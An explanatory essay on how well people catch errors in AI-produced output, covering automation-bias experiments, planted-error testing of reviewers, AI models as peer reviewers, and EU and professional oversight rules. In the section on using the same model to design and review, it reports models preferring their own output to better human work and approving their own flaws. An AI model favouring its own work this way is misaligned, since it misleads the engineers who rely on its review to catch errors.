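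The 199 participants, again online workers, looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to reduce carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could have noticed the missing ingredient by comparing the list with the picture.

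| Help from the AI | Right ingredient when the AI was right | Right ingredient when it was wrong | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 49% | – | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 72% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| One of the three procedures | 67% | 27% | 52% | 57% |

The first column of results is derived from the others. On the questions that the AI got wrong, half of the people working alone found the right ingredient, but hardly anyone who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away did. The procedures raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%. They also seem to have raised the false rejection rate, from about 28% to 33%, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score. On these figures, d′, the measure of how well people tell right from wrong, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Both values are low, but the increase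 means that the higher catch rate didn't come only from extra caution.

Whether the AI helps overall depends on how often it is right. If the percentages in the table stayed the same however accurate the AI was, an AI with instant explanations would have to be right more than 56% of the time to be better than no AI. With one of the procedures, 45% would be enough. The best agent in CADWorld succeeded far less than 45% of the time, although people would presumably learn to distrust an AI that failed so often.

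Participants who decided first did not do significantly better or worse than those who waited or clicked. Fewer than 50 people tried each procedure, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Participants tended to trust and like the AI less in the versions where they caught more of its errors. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, their rate of finding the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29%, compared with 9% to 26% for the others. A clear gap appeared only when participants also had to pick the best replacement.

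The apartment experiments offer some further support for having people make their own estimates first. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. When they later saw the model's predictions, those who also saw its formula corrected its worst errors as well as those who didn't. That experiment differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so the early estimates may not fully explain the result.

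In a pilot for the same experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price just before showing them the model's prediction. People who had seen the simplest formula on earlier apartments began to give estimates close to the model's, apparently because they had learned the formula and were applying it themselves. An engineer who has used the same design tool for a year may also learn to anticipate its output, and a judgment made before seeing that output would then be less independent than it looks.

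Before opening the software's report, an engineer could write down roughly what the peak stress should be, where it should occur and which load should cause it. A large disagreement with the report would then be a reason to look again, much as a surprising throw was in the catapult experiment. Sketching a rival bracket would take longer, probably hours, and a difference between the two brackets would be little evidence of whether either is sound. The suggestion to predict first is an extrapolation, since no experiment seems to have tested it with AI designs and practising engineers.

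### Planted errors as a running test

None of these aids measures how well an organisation's reviewers are doing. Airports measure this for their X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage and recording who notices them, a practice called threat image projection. A design office could do the same by putting a few known errors into the designs its engineers review.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment at an American breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, into the radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those cases. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

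The images were the same, so most of the difference probably came from the setting. In ordinary screening, cancer is so rare that radiologists expect to find nothing. A test session can therefore make reviewers look much better than they are in daily work, and most experiments on review are test sessions. This session may also have made the radiologists more willing to raise an alarm, which would have increased false alarms.

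This creates a problem for anyone who plants errors. To measure a catch rate of around 70% to within 10 percentage points, an office needs about 80 planted errors. Suppose it reviews 500 designs a year, 25 of them flawed. Adding 80 flawed designs in one year would raise the flawed share from 5% to 18%, which might make the reviewers more alert. The extra alertness would be welcome if the planting continued, but the measured catch rate would no longer describe review without planted errors. Pooling results from several reviewers and spreading the errors over a few years would disturb the work less, but the answer would take longer and there would be no reliable score for any individual.

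The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers in the EduPanel experiment caught large errors nearly twice as often as small ones, so an office could get almost any catch rate by choosing how obvious to make the errors. The most realistic errors to plant would be flaws that earlier reviews missed and a test or customer later exposed. The office should also include some designs known to be sound, as Evans and colleagues included healthy cases, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. It also needs a dependable record of what it planted, so that no design with a planted error reaches the workshop.

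Even a well-run programme of planting flawed designs tests reviewers only on flaws that somebody has thought of. An office that has never considered a certain load, for example, will not plant a design that fails under it.

### AI as a second reader

An AI reviewer can read every file and doesn't get tired, so it is an obvious candidate for a second reader. In the largest comparison with human experts, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected the original peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

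Of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 60.0% met that standard, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's best-rated human reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from the best-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

These percentages are higher for reviewers who make only a few, good criticisms. The researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, and the AI reviews averaged 4.2. Human reviews averaged 8.8, including small points that an author might still find useful. If the best-rated humans wrote reviews of average length, about 4.2 of their criticisms per paper passed, compared with about 2.5 of GPT-5.2's. Without the limit, an AI might have made more good criticisms or more bad ones.

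The study also doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody had planted errors in the papers, all 82 were eventually published, and flaws that every reviewer missed weren't counted. The ground truth was a scientist's opinion of each criticism. The AI reviewers wrote in a fixed format, a claim followed by quotations and comments, so the scientists could probably tell which criticisms came from an AI. The quotations may also have raised those criticisms' ratings for evidence.

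The study does give a good measure of whether an AI adds anything to a human review. About 26% of the AI criticisms raised an issue that no human reviewer had raised, or roughly one per AI review. But by the study's measure, the AI reviewers overlapped with each other by 21%, compared with 3% for the humans. A second AI reviewer would therefore add less than a second person with the same hit rate, because two AI reviewers share more blind spots than two people do.

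Kim and colleagues list 16 weaknesses that the AI reviewers had and the humans did not. Three of them account for most of the incorrect criticisms: the AI reviewers did not know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over several long files, or treated minor issues as serious. The first two could easily occur in a design review, since a drawing, a load specification and a simulation report are usually separate documents. The models in the study are no longer the newest, but somewhat later ones were still far from perfect on an automated benchmark built from the same ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the three that the researchers name, with an F1 of 50.5%. F1 combines the share of valid criticisms that a reviewer finds with the share of its own criticisms that are valid.

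In engineering, Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, in *AI Judges in Design*, had AI models rate early design sketches after seeing nine examples with an expert's ratings. The best models agreed with experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other, and on some measures better. The researchers single out uniqueness, creativity and drawing quality for this result, but not usefulness or technical goodness, which were also rated and are closer to what a safety reviewer has to judge. An AI that copied expert ratings perfectly would also copy any mistakes the experts made, so it could save them time without catching more errors.

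Using the same model to design and to review adds another risk. The research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work, and in November 2026 it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference could approve its own flawed bracket and criticise an engineer's sound one. Using a reviewer model from another company might reduce the problem, though the three AI reviewers of the *Nature* papers came from three companies and their reviews still overlapped heavily.

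An AI reader is probably safest in a role where its mistakes do little harm. If it can only add concerns to an engineer's list, a false one takes some time to dismiss. If it can also clear a design, the engineer may stop looking when it raises no concerns, as the Nottingham readers did when a mammogram was unmarked. Engineers could avoid some of that by finishing their own review before opening the AI's.

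### What the rules ask of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires makers to provide high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

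Awareness is a modest goal, since the doctors who followed the errors planted in GPT-4o's output had all taken a course on AI that taught this kind of caution. The strictest part of Article 14 covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule sets the number of reviewers but not how many false matches they must catch.

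The Act became law in 2024 and originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety certification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The delay would not change what Article 14 requires of a reviewer.

Most design software falls outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems. That category covers listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one. A program that controls a machine's emergency stop could qualify, but one that only proposed the shape of the machine's bracket normally would not, even if the bracket's failure could kill someone. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research,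 an exemption that would cover many tools for finding molecules and materials.

Professional rules cover more design work, because they apply to the engineer whatever software produced the drawing. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans in a subject where they lack competence, or plans that were not prepared under their direction and control. State licensing laws impose similar duties. An engineer who signs an AI-generated design therefore cannot pass responsibility for it to the software. But many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so the drawing of a bracket made in a company's own factory may not need an engineer's seal.

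None of these rules requires anyone to measure a reviewer's catch rate. The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate the system is, but not how accurate the person checking it is. Under the professional rules, an engineer who signs carelessly can lose a licence or face a lawsuit, and the maze experiment with payments suggests that higher stakes make people check more. But the participants knew they would be paid for each correct answer, while an engineer may wait years to learn that a signed design was flawed, or never find out.
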